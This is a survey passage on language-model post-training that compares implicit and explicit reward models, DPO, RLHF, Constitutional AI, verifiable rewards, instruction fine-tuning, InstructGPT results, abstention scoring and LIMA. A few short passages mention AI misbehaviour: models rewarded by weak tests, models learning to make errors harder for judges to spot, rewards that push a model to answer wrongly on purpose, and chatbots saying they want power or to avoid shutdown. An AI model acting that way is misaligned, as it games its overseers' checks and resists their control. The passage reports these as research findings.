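In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), Razin, Lin and colleagues traced much of the gap to the implicit reward's dependence on exact wording. An ordinary reward model computes its score from the vector at the last token, which reflects the meaning of the whole response. Raising the score of one response therefore tends to raise the scores of others that mean the same thing. An implicit reward adds up changes in the probabilities of individual tokens. The probabilities of all possible tokens at each position must sum to 1, so making one word more probable can make its synonyms less probable.

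The researchers showed this with prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses that agree and four that disagree, and trained both kinds of reward model to score agreement higher. Both ranked the original responses perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the ordinary reward model still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit one was right only about 2% of the time. Training had led it to score certain words for agreement over others with the same meaning.

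They then trained six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on two real datasets, UltraFeedback and RewardMATH. RewardMATH contains right and wrong solutions to math problems.

| Trained on | Tested on | Ordinary reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New comparisons from the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
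| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | New comparisons from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The third row is an exception. When the subject changed from chat to mathematics and code, the implicit reward was about ten points more accurate, and Razin and colleagues leave open why. This doesn't contradict Lin and colleagues, who tested neither mathematics nor code, but it means the implicit reward is not always worse on unfamiliar data.

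The ordinary reward models also left larger gaps between the scores of different responses, which should speed up reinforcement learning.

### Why the longer route often works better

These results concern how well a model judges responses, but developers mostly care about the policy. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, ask why training a reward model first should produce a better policy. A reward model learns only from the comparisons, so it can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons do. The responses the policy writes during reinforcement learning add no human judgements, because the reward model scores them.

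Both routes look for the policy that makes the recorded choices most probable. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two routes reach the same policy if optimisation is perfect, the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of scoring rules, and the network can represent the best policy.

Their experiments gave a different result. They trained Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They trained one policy with ordinary DPO on human comparisons. For another, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, had the policy write 25 summaries of each post, and ran DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries, a method they call online DPO. Both policies used the same starting model, optimiser and settings, so they differed only in their training pairs.

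GPT-4o judged the summaries. The online policy's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than the ordinary policy's, and the gap stayed about the same when the researchers used fewer human comparisons. A round of online DPO also improved a policy that had already been through ordinary DPO, although the reward model was trained on exactly the same comparisons.

Swamy and colleagues considered several explanations. One is that a policy learns more from its own responses, but they argue that this doesn't supply a mechanism, since the labels for those responses still come from the old comparisons. Another is that ordinary DPO fails to keep the policy close to the reference model. But other researchers had added an explicit KL penalty to DPO without closing the whole gap, and both policies in this experiment used the same form of regularisation.

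More samples might also make a policy easier to optimise, even if they contain no new information. If so, adding prompts should have helped, but when the researchers nearly tripled the training set for online DPO, the win rate hardly changed. Another possibility is that reward models make better use of varied data. To test this, the researchers replaced the human comparisons with pairs of responses from a single model, labelled by GPT-4o. A round of online DPO still improved the policy trained with ordinary DPO.

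A more promising explanation was that the ordinary reward model scores unfamiliar responses more accurately. It did pick better summaries from a set of samples than the implicit reward model did. But it was also more accurate on held-out comparisons from its own training distribution, which this explanation doesn't account for.

### Judging may be simpler than producing

Swamy and colleagues settle on the explanation that, for many tasks, a rule for judging responses is simpler than a rule for producing them. They give the example of a maze, where judging a path only requires checking that it reaches the exit without going through a wall, but producing one requires a policy that gives the right direction from every square.

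Networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple rules than complex ones. A reward model can therefore learn a simple scoring rule from a limited set of comparisons, and reinforcement learning then only has to find a policy that scores well under that rule. DPO searches among all policies, including many that fit the comparisons but don't correspond to any simple scoring rule.

The researchers first checked that judging summaries is fairly simple. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better. They then tried to eliminate online DPO's advantage by making summaries as hard to judge as to write.

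In one test, the policy wrote two-word summaries, which took almost no planning, and online DPO raised the win rate by about one point at most. The other test scored summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with one written by a person. A model can judge summaries this way only if it can predict the person's summary, and then it could write that summary itself. Online DPO did not improve the ROUGE-L score, but another pass of ordinary DPO raised it slightly, so there was still room to improve.

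Both of these risky predictions came true. But shortening the summaries or changing the score also changes other things, and Swamy and colleagues say it is hard to rule out the rival explanations conclusively. They also sampled each policy's responses in a single batch, whereas PPO would keep sampling as the policy changed. All of these experiments concern one task.

### Objections and conditions

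Razin and colleagues object to one version of this argument, that when good responses are hard to produce, an implicit reward might be inaccurate because its network has to learn to produce them as well as judge them. They prove that the network can judge responses accurately without learning to produce good ones. It only needs to make correct responses more probable than they were under the reference model. If a correct response started with a probability of one in a trillion, making it a thousand times more probable would give it a high implicit reward, but the model would still almost never write it.

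They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check but can be very hard to find. On new networks, the implicit reward distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model. The language model behind the implicit reward never produced a correct route when asked to write one.

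So the difficulty of producing responses doesn't explain the implicit reward's lower accuracy, though it could still explain why DPO produces worse policies, as Razin and colleagues accept. Their own explanation, that the implicit reward is sensitive to wording, may also contribute. But it doesn't obviously predict that the gap would vanish for two-word summaries, since one of their proofs shows that an implicit reward can fail on unseen words even when each response is a single token.

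Shi and colleagues find that, with unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, whether RLHF or DPO does better depends on what the reward model and the policy can represent. If the reward model can represent people's true preferences but the policy can't represent the ideal behaviour, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better. If the policy can represent the ideal behaviour but the reward model can't represent those preferences, DPO does at least as well as RLHF, because RLHF optimises the wrong score. If both models are inadequate, either method can do better.

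Experiments with GPT-2 Large fit this pattern. RLHF did better than DPO when half of the policy's layers were frozen to limit what it could learn, and DPO did better when the reward model was limited instead. All the experiments used another reward model in place of people, and the language model was tiny by current standards.

Shi and colleagues think RLHF has the advantage when comparisons are limited, as they are for real developers. A reward model scores the finished response, whereas a policy's probabilities for each token must in effect reflect how well the rest of the response is likely to turn out. Preferences that depend on only a few features are therefore simple for the reward model but not for the policy. In their mathematical example, the reward model's error is proportional to (k ln d)/n and the DPO policy's to d/n, where n is the number of comparisons, d is the number of features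 and k is the number of features that matter.

The paper cites evidence that about 4% to 8% of features can be enough for a good reward model. With 4,096 features and 5% of them in use, k ln d is about 1,700, so the reward model would need fewer than half as many comparisons, ignoring constants. This reduction is useful but not overwhelming, and the guarantee is weaker for a reward model that is practical to compute. The example also covers only responses of two tokens.

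DPO is therefore a reasonable choice when a developer has a capable model, suitable comparisons and little computing power. A separate reward model is more useful when the developer wants to score many new responses, as in repeated rounds of training.

### AI judges and written principles

DPO still needs someone to compare responses. *Constitutional AI*, a method from Anthropic, keeps the reward model but replaces many of the human judges with a language model. Developers write a list of principles, the constitution, which the language model uses to judge which of two responses is better. The reward model learns from these comparisons in the usual way, so this is still preference training.

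*Constitutional AI* (2022) reports training a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. Crowdworkers preferred it to assistants trained on human harm labels that Anthropic had collected earlier. One aim was to stop the assistant from avoiding difficult questions and have it explain its objections to harmful requests. Another was to make the objective faster to change, since a developer can edit the principles and run the judge again without paying for new human labels.

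*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares alignment with the way judges apply law, describes the remaining human role as mostly choosing the principles. A principle such as "choose the less harmful response" doesn't specify what counts as harm, so the judging model has to rely on what it learned in its own training. If it misapplies the principle, it may repeat the error in thousands of comparisons, and asking it again won't cancel the error out.

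The principles can be very short. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tried replacing a detailed list with roughly "do what's best for humanity". They were concerned that human feedback may miss subtle problems, such as a chatbot saying that it wants power or wants to avoid being shut down. Feedback based on written principles effectively stopped models from saying such things. They concluded that general and specific principles are both useful. Their result concerns what the models said, which may differ from what the models would do.

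The strongest recent result for AI-supplied comparisons, and for DPO, is the improvement in Olmo 3 Think after a DPO stage. But much of the standard for which response was better came from choosing a large model and a small one to supply the pairs, rather than from written principles.

### Written verdicts and rubrics

An ordinary reward model returns only a number. A generative judge is a language model that writes its assessment, often with some reasoning before the verdict. Swamy and colleagues used GPT-4o in this way to evaluate their summaries, instructing it to judge accuracy, coverage and coherence, compare the two summaries in one sentence, and then name the better one. The people who write such instructions choose the criteria, but the judge interprets them for each summary.

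Reasoning helps most when a judge has to work something out. On RewardBench 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the top-scoring reward model at mathematics, but not at most other tasks. A generative judge also takes much more compute to run, because it generates text for every judgement, and its written explanation doesn't make the verdict reliable.

A developer can also ask a language model whether a response is good and use the probability of the answer "Yes" as the score. Razin and colleagues found that this kind of judge behaves much like an ordinary reward model and doesn't share the implicit reward's sensitivity to wording.

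A rubric breaks the judgement into parts. For the story about a wise frog, the items might be that the frog does something wise, that the story has an ending and that it stays under 500 words. A language model checks each item, and a program adds up the points. The item scores make it easier to find out why a response scored badly. People, or a model that they instruct, still decide what goes on the list and how many points each item is worth. A dull story could satisfy every item, and training on the total doesn't reward a policy for improving anything that the rubric leaves out.

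Training on rubric scores is not preference training in the strict sense. But the chatbots that developers use as judges have usually had preference training themselves, so their scores may reflect the human comparisons used to train them.

### Rewards from programs

For some tasks, a program can supply the reward. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes how JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools, trained a coding assistant this way. The assistant, Mellum 2, has 12 billion parameters and comes in two versions, one that answers directly and one that reasons first. JetBrains trained each version with reinforcement learning on about 260,000 prompts.

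The check depends on the task. For many coding prompts, the program runs the model's code, and the reward is the share of tests the code passes. For mathematics, the program compares the final answer with the correct one. When the model has to use office software, such as a calendar, the program repeats the model's actions and checks whether they lead to the right result. If the program can't score a response, the reward is zero. But if the checking system itself fails, it tries again so that the model isn't penalised for that failure.

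The reinforcement learning algorithm is a variant of GRPO. If all the responses to a prompt receive the same reward, the trainer discards them because they don't indicate what to change. This happens easily with right-or-wrong rewards, so the policy generates about 1.5 times as many responses as the trainer needs.

Fatigue and confident prose don't affect a program that checks responses, but people still choose the tasks and write the tests. Weak tests can reward the wrong behavior just as weak judges can, as happened in the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues. Even when the tests are correct, training on them can weaken other qualities. Kojic and colleagues limited the number of multiple-choice questions because they had seen that too many could make the model worse at following instructions.

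There is good evidence that these rewards work on tasks with checkable answers. Reinforcement learning that mostly used such rewards improved Olmo 3 Think even without DPO.

### What recent recipes use

Kojic and colleagues say they chose verifiable rewards over RLHF because a program could check the answer to every prompt in their training data, so they didn't need to train a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal". This makes sense for a coding assistant, since a test result is usually more reliable than a prediction of what people would prefer. But the claim that a program could check every answer seems too strong. Their list of checking systems includes a language model that grades free-form responses, and its grades contain errors too, even if JetBrains didn't train it.

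Meta's 2026 recipe for its chatbot characters still relies on human comparisons and reward models, because nobody can write a program that checks whether a conversation is engaging. Olmo 3 Instruct, from late 2025, combines several of the alternatives.

Mellum 2 has no preference training stage, but it still has to hold a conversation and refuse harmful requests. JetBrains trained it to do much of this through instruction fine-tuning, using examples of ordinary chat and safe responses.

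## What instruction fine-tuning teaches and what preference training adds

JetBrains taught Mellum 2 to chat and to refuse harmful requests by having it imitate examples, so it isn't obvious what training on comparisons would have added. The answer lies partly in the two training objectives and partly in other factors, such as who writes the responses. These factors usually change at the same time as the objective, so good or bad results are attributed to all of them together.

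### The instruction fine-tuning loss

For a prompt x and a demonstration y with T tokens, instruction fine-tuning minimises

loss = −[ln π(y₁|x) + ln π(y₂|x, y₁) + … + ln π(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_(T−1))]

Each π is the probability that the model gives to a token of the demonstration, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Suppose a contractor's frog story begins "The frog waited", each word is one token, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. Their losses are 0.69, 1.61 and 0.11, which add up to 2.41. Training pushes hardest to raise the probability of "frog", which is the lowest of the three. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the whole response, so the losses of all its tokens add up to −ln π(y|x). Lowering this total makes the contractor's story more likely.

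This loss counts a clumsy sentence in the demonstration as much as a brilliant one, and a false statement as much as a true one, because it doesn't depend on how good the story is.

Base training uses the same loss on web text. In fine-tuning, developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss, so the model learns to write responses and not users' messages, as Lambert explains in his second lecture. They also adjust the parameters much less, with a typical learning rate of 0.00001 compared with 0.0003 in base training. In a modern chatbot, the program also puts markers around each message to show who is speaking. The model learns to stop by learning to predict the marker that ends a response.

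### One prompt under both methods

Suppose a user asks for a colour of the rainbow in one word. The model outputs "red" with probability 0.5, "green" with probability 0.3 and "brown" with probability 0.2. A contractor's demonstration is "green". For reinforcement learning, suppose the reward is 1 for a colour in the rainbow and 0 for any other colour.

The table shows how each method raises or lowers the raw numbers that the output layer turns into probabilities. The last column is an average over the responses the model might sample.

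| Response | Starting probability | Push from the demonstration | Average push from reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.10 |
| Green | 0.3 | +0.7 | +0.06 |
| Brown | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.16 |

Suppose the demonstrated answer is "green", "red" is also correct, and "brown" is wrong. Imitation pushes "red" down more than "brown" because its loss treats every answer except the demonstration alike. Reinforcement learning raises both correct answers and lowers the wrong one. Given a comparison in which "green" beats "brown", DPO raises the logit for "green" and lowers the logit for "brown" by equal amounts, and at first leaves the logit for "red" unchanged.

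Over many demonstrations, the damage to "red" largely disappears. If half of the contractors write "red" and half write "green", the model learns to say each about half the time. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, discusses this problem as the diversity argument for reinforcement learning, but isn't convinced that it matters much because imitation works well in practice.

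Mistakes are a more lasting problem for instruction fine-tuning. If one contractor in twenty writes "brown", a model that imitates them perfectly outputs "brown" 5% of the time. Reinforcement learning keeps lowering that probability towards zero as long as the reward is correct. But it does nothing to preserve both correct answers, and in the table the probability of the more common one rises faster.

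### Three differences that usually come together

When someone reports that RLHF beat instruction fine-tuning, the two methods normally differed in at least three ways. In RLHF, the data records judgements of responses instead of examples to copy, the model being trained writes the responses itself, and training uses bad responses as well as good ones. Other methods differ from instruction fine-tuning in only some of these ways.

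| Method | What the data supplies | Who writes the responses | Uses bad responses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction fine-tuning | Demonstrations | People or another model | No |
| Rejection sampling | Scores from a reward model | Usually the model before this round of training | Only to discard them |
| DPO on an existing dataset | Comparisons | Often other models | Yes |
| RLHF with PPO | Comparisons, through a reward model | The model being trained | Yes |

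The best evidence on how the source of the training text affects results comes from the experiment by Swamy and colleagues. Online DPO, which trains on the policy's own responses, beat ordinary DPO with the same human comparisons. Both methods use comparisons instead of demonstrations, and both use bad responses, so neither of these differences from instruction fine-tuning can explain the gain. However, online DPO also needed a reward model to label the new pairs, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the source.

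Goldberg uses learning theory to argue for training on bad responses as well as good ones. A careless teacher who only gives demonstrations can mislead a learner by leaving out the examples that would rule out a wrong idea. The omission does less harm if the learner can act on the idea and be told it is wrong, but this requires a situation in which the idea leads to a mistake. InstructGPT had been through reinforcement learning and still went along with the question about eating socks. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened because few of its training prompts contained a false premise.

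Bad responses also matter less when the score is simply right or wrong. Suppose a developer samples colours from the current model, keeps every correct answer and fine-tunes on those. The average pushes on "red", "green" and "brown" are in the same proportions as in the last column of the table. Raising the probabilities of the correct answers lowers that of "brown", because the probabilities must add up to 1. Using the wrong answers too makes the update less noisy but doesn't change its average direction. With finer scores, however, keeping only the responses above a cut-off loses information, because a response that barely passes counts as much as an excellent one.

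### Fine-tuning on top-rated samples

This kind of selection caused confusion in 2022, when users of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 noticed that it was strangely confident about particular outcomes and many blamed RLHF. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* corrects an online post that had made this claim, explaining that OpenAI hadn't used RLHF on that model. A comment below the correction quotes OpenAI's later statement that it had fine-tuned the model on human demonstrations and on model responses that labellers rated 7 out of 7. OpenAI did use PPO to train the model's successor, text-davinci-003.

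A rating of 7 out of 7 isn't a comparison, so by the definition used here text-davinci-002 had no preference training in that step. If a reward model trained on comparisons had picked the same responses, the step would have counted, even though the calculation and the result would have been identical. The boundary is a little arbitrary in this case, but it is still useful because it separates judgements people made directly from predictions that a model can get wrong.

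This case also shows why inferring a model's training from its behaviour is risky. According to the same discussion, Jan Leike, one of InstructGPT's developers, said the highly rated responses came from a mix of previously trained models. It is unclear from the discussion whether any of those models had been through RLHF, but if some had, a model trained to imitate their responses would have picked up their habits.

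### Which behaviours each method targets

In the usual division of labour, Lambert says, instruction tuning teaches the format and reward models provide the signal. Demonstrations suit behaviour that is easy to show. A few of them teach the model that an answer follows a question, that the response should end, and that "summarise" and "translate" are different tasks. Adding examples of a new kind of task helps the model recognise a wider range of requests.

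Comparisons are well suited to teaching behaviour that is a matter of degree. Any story about a frog answers a request for one, but some are funnier, some follow the request more closely, and some contain advice that a child shouldn't follow. A single demonstration doesn't show which alternatives would have been too blunt or too cautious. A judge who sees two responses side by side can usually tell which has the better tone, even if she couldn't have written either.

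There are many exceptions. OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021) describes changing a model's behaviour on sensitive topics through imitation alone. The researchers chose the topics, described the behaviour they wanted and wrote a small set of matching examples. Fine-tuning on these produced statistically significant improvements without harming performance on other tasks, and worked better on larger models. Mellum 2 learned its refusals in a similar way. Imitation can also teach bad habits of tone. Yang and colleagues, for example, traced flattery in personal advice largely to instruction fine-tuning.

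Preference training can also improve format and ability. Labellers found that InstructGPT followed explicit limits, such as answering in two paragraphs or less, more often than GPT-3. DPO improved Olmo 3 Think's reasoning results.

Preference training also doesn't automatically make a model cautious. Ouyang and colleagues prompted their models to be biased, then measured the toxicity of the responses with an automatic scorer. At 175 billion parameters, the toxicity scores were 0.256 for the SFT model, 0.285 for GPT-3 and 0.400 for InstructGPT. OpenAI had told its labellers to put helpfulness first during training, so they had rewarded obeying such instructions.

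So the division describes what each method teaches easily, and therefore what developers tend to use it for, but it doesn't limit what either can teach. Developers who can write good examples of caution can teach it through instruction fine-tuning, and preference training will teach obedience if the judges reward it.

### What InstructGPT gained at each stage

InstructGPT is still the standard evidence for adding preference training to instruction fine-tuning. OpenAI trained models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters in three stages: instruction fine-tuning on 13,000 prompts, reward model training on 33,000, and reinforcement learning on 31,000. It then tested the models on prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training.

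The researchers also tested whether existing instruction datasets would have done as well. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and on T0, two collections of public language tasks with instructions attached, using about a million examples from each. The table shows how often labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to other models of the same size.

| Compared with | InstructGPT preferred |
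|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3, with worked examples in the prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on OpenAI's demonstrations (SFT) | 73.4% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 78% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 79% |

Labellers preferred the responses of even the smallest InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. Labellers who had produced none of the training data ranked the models similarly.

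The FLAN and T0 results show the effect of data more than the effect of preference training. All three instruction-tuned models learned by imitation, yet labellers preferred OpenAI's SFT model to the FLAN model about 70% of the time and to the T0 model about 73% of the time. Better demonstrations therefore made about as much difference as adding preference training did. Ouyang and colleagues point out that classification and question answering dominate public datasets because they are easy to mark, but made up only about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on a million examples of the wrong kind improved it about as much as a well-chosen prompt did.

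A single set of Bradley-Terry scores doesn't fit these win rates well. If it did, InstructGPT's lead over the SFT model and the SFT model's lead over the FLAN model would together predict that InstructGPT beats the FLAN model 87% of the time, but the actual figure was 78%. Such win rates therefore don't reliably show how much of the improvement comes from each stage.

The comparison with the SFT model matters most here, and 73.4% is a large margin, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference training. The final reinforcement learning runs started from a model trained for two passes through the demonstrations, with some of GPT-3's original training text mixed in, whereas the SFT model in the comparison had sixteen passes. The choice of starting point seemed to make little difference. InstructGPT was also trained on tens of thousands of extra rankings, so part of its lead may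 come from having more human labels of any kind.

The SFT model that InstructGPT beat had also benefited from the labellers' comparisons, because OpenAI used the reward model trained on them to choose the final SFT version. After one pass through the demonstrations, the SFT model began to get worse at predicting demonstrations it hadn't seen. But further passes raised its reward model scores and the labellers' ratings, so OpenAI kept training. This shows that the imitation loss is a poor guide to what people like, even when the model is trained by imitation.

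### Did preference training reduce made-up facts?

InstructGPT added unsupported information less often than GPT-3 in one evaluation, but that evaluation doesn't show that preference training reduced made-up facts more than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) did. Labellers checked tasks such as summarising, where everything in the response should come from text in the prompt. They found unsupported information in 21% of InstructGPT's responses and 41% of GPT-3's. The chart behind these figures also includes the SFT models, and a reader commenting on Goldberg's essay pointed out that they made things up less often than the models trained with PPO. Another reader replied that the chart combines three sizes of model, and that SFT's advantage is small and appears only at 175 billion parameters.

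TruthfulQA tests something different. Its 817 questions invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack, and the model has to answer from its own knowledge. Ouyang and colleagues report these results for the largest models, using a prompt with six worked examples:

| Model | True | True and informative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28.4% | 25.1% |
| SFT | 51.5% | 27.1% |
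| PPO only | 75.5% | 75.2% |
| InstructGPT | 71.2% | 68.9% |

The SFT model gave true responses much more often than GPT-3, but nearly half of them contained no useful information. Preference training made responses more often both true and informative. This gain is large, but it depends on model size and the prompt. Among models with 1.3 billion parameters, InstructGPT scored 28.5% in the last column and SFT scored 26.7%. When the prompt also told the largest models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain, the SFT model's responses were true 85.2% of the time and InstructGPT's only 61.0%. Other language models scored the responses for all of these figures, and the human evaluations showed only a small improvement over GPT-3.

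### Knowing when not to answer

John Schulman, another of InstructGPT's developers, argued in a 2023 talk reported by The Decoder that imitation is likely to encourage models to make things up. He gave the example of a demonstration that asks for the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo and answers "Solo". If the model learned this fact in base training, the demonstration teaches it to state what it knows; otherwise, it teaches the model to produce a plausible title without knowing whether it is right. Conversely, a demonstration that says "I don't know" teaches a model that knows the answer to withhold it. The contractor can't avoid either mistake, because she doesn't know what the model knows. Leo Gao had earlier argued in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* that training on expert demonstrations leaves a model's confidence out of line with its knowledge.

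Rewards can give the model a reason to abstain at the right time. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and an error earns −3. A model that is right with probability p expects to earn

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

by answering, which is more than 0 only if p is above 75%. At 80% confidence, answering earns 0.2 on average. At 60%, it loses 0.6, so the model should abstain. If an error costs c points, the threshold is c/(1 + c), and a developer can set it wherever the product needs it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the subject, recommends this kind of scoring. It blames the usual practice of giving "I don't know" and a wrong answer the same mark, under which a guess can never do worse than an honest admission.

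Imitation doesn't set such a threshold. If contractors know the answers to 95% of the questions and write "I don't know" for the rest, the model learns to abstain about 5% of the time, on the kinds of question that contractors find hard. The loss doesn't account for the model's own confidence. Schulman concludes that imitation can teach a model how to express doubt, and reinforcement learning can then teach it when to do so. Goldberg adds that reinforcement learning can't reward "I don't know" if the model never produces it, so some demonstrations have to come first.

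Schulman and Goldberg expect the problem to be worse when one model imitates another. A small model that copies ChatGPT's answers will copy many facts it never learned, and may also copy refusals to answer questions it could have answered. Their warning applies to current recipes such as Olmo 3 Instruct's, in which GPT-4.1 and other models write many of the demonstrations.

Readers of Goldberg's essay objected that fine-tuning changes the whole network, so the model could learn the missing fact. He had partly anticipated this. Memorising one answer does no harm, but it doesn't help with the next question, and fine-tuning is meant to teach behaviour that carries over. It would take an experiment to find out how much the model memorises and how much it learns to bluff. Goldberg writes that his argument "provably holds", but his essay doesn't include an experiment.

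Demonstrations can also be matched to what the model knows. A developer can ask the model each question twenty times, check the answers, and write "I don't know" demonstrations only for questions it usually gets wrong. Training still uses the instruction fine-tuning loss, but the demonstrations now depend on tests of the model's own answers. Schulman's argument is therefore more about the source of the text and the feedback on it than about imitation itself.

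### What the judge has to notice

The 75% threshold assumes that the judge catches every error. Suppose she catches each one with probability d and gives the others full marks. Answering then earns p + (1 − p)(1 − 4d) on average, and the threshold falls to (4d − 1)/(4d). If she catches half of the errors, the threshold is 50%. If she catches a quarter or fewer, guessing scores at least as well on average as not answering, however unsure the model is. In one of the reading experiments by Wen and colleagues, judges accepted 65% of the wrong responses after RLHF. At that rate, the threshold would be below 30%, and a model could lower it further by learning to make its errors harder to spot.

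A second difficulty is that with ordinary comparisons, nobody chooses the scores of 1, 0 and −3. The reward model infers the gaps between scores from how often one kind of response beats another. Suppose judges prefer a correct answer to "I don't know" 90% of the time, and prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry gaps are then about 2.2 and 0.4, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever confidence is above about 16%. To recover the 75% threshold, the gap between abstaining and being wrong would have to be three times the gap between being right and abstaining. Schulman said that OpenAI's ranking-based reward model didn't show how much worse a wrong answer was, and that labellers often lacked the information to check a claim.

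Recent work therefore tends to use questions with known answers instead of human comparisons. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* describes a method that trains the model to state its confidence alongside each answer. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated confidence and that 1 or 0. A model that is right with probability p earns its highest average reward, p², by stating exactly p, so the method encourages both accuracy and honest confidence.

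Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, warn that a badly designed reward can encourage a model to answer wrongly on purpose, so that it can be sure its answer is wrong. The MIT method would have this flaw if it kept the Brier penalty but dropped the reward for being correct. On a question where the model has an even chance of being right, an honest attempt would receive an average penalty of 0.25, while a deliberate error with a stated confidence of zero would receive no penalty.

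Schulman's argument is a good reason to give a model feedback on its own answers and penalise its mistakes. It is a weaker reason to use preference training in particular, because people's comparisons penalise a mistake only when the judges can recognise it.

### LIMA and the claim that alignment is superficial

The most influential case for imitation alone is *LIMA* (2023), which fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no preference training. Crowdworkers compared the model's responses to 300 test prompts, one per prompt, with those of other models. LIMA beat OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which had been through RLHF, and a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. A separate analysis rated half of LIMA's responses excellent. Judges preferred LIMA's response or called it a tie in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, according to an expert's answer quoted in *OpenScholar*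 (2024).

Based on this, the researchers proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns nearly all of its knowledge and abilities in base training, and that alignment mostly teaches it which style to use with people.

LIMA is good evidence that a capable base model needs few examples to become a decent chatbot, but much weaker evidence about whether preference training is worth adding. LIMA and text-davinci-003 started from different base models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the fine-tuning method from the effect of the base model. A fair test would give LIMA preference training and see whether people liked the result better. OpenAI's experiment with InstructGPT was closer to that design, and people clearly preferred the model with preference training. The 43% figure means that judges preferred GPT-4 outright in the other 57% of cases.

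LIMA also relies on people judging quality, but they did so before training instead of during it, by carefully selecting the 1,000 examples they thought were good.

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) tested the claim about abilities more directly by fine-tuning one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's examples and others on the same number of examples of a specific task. The specialised models did far better on their tasks than the copy trained on LIMA. No result could count against the hypothesis if its defenders explained every improvement, including this one, by saying that the examples brought out an ability the model already had.

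*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) similarly criticises the hypothesis for vague terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". It notes that supporters rely on separate kinds of evidence: that a model can be adapted with only a few examples, by changing only a few parameters, or with just a good prompt. These needn't go together, since training on a thousand examples could change every parameter in the network. The paper proposes a definition based on algorithmic information theory, which measures how complex something is by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

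Showing that alignment can be superficial doesn't show that it usually is. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) argues that earlier studies achieved some alignment with superficial methods but never measured how much of an ordinary aligned model's training was superficial.

Changes in practice have made the hypothesis harder to defend in its original form. In the RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, Lambert rejects the idea that post-training is a cosmetic layer and points to how far it has come. By his figures, Tülu 3's instruction fine-tuning used about 300 million tokens, and about a year later Olmo 3's instruction data for reasoning came to about 20 billion, far more than teaching a format would require. Olmo 3's base training also included some instruction data and reasoning traces, so when a recent base model learns to chat from a handful of examples, it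 may be drawing on training that earlier researchers would have called alignment.

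## How each kind of training carries over to deployment

OpenAI tested InstructGPT on prompts from new customers of the same product, but a released chatbot faces situations that differ more from its training. No developer can train on every situation, so a model's behaviour in new ones depends on how well its training carries over, which may vary between imitation and preference training.

### What changes after release

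New users may want things that the original labellers didn't. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the preferences of new labellers well, but those labellers worked from the same guidelines. More recent comparisons of training methods mostly use a language model as the judge, so they are weak evidence of whether new users would be satisfied.

Of the ways deployment can differ from training, researchers have studied new subjects the most. For example, a model trained to summarise posts from the discussion website Reddit might have to summarise a newspaper article. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024; this is Robert Kirk, not the Kirk who led the PRISM study) tested three training methods under this kind of change. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan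 and Aletras, 2026) tested six.

There is much less evidence about other languages. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained a Qwen model on mathematics and gave it a Chinese-language exam, among other tests. Reinforcement learning raised its exam score from 40.1 to 43.6. After imitation, the score ranged from 28.2 to 53.8, depending on which responses the model imitated. But the exam measures whether answers are correct, so a model could pass it and still be rude or unhelpful in Chinese.

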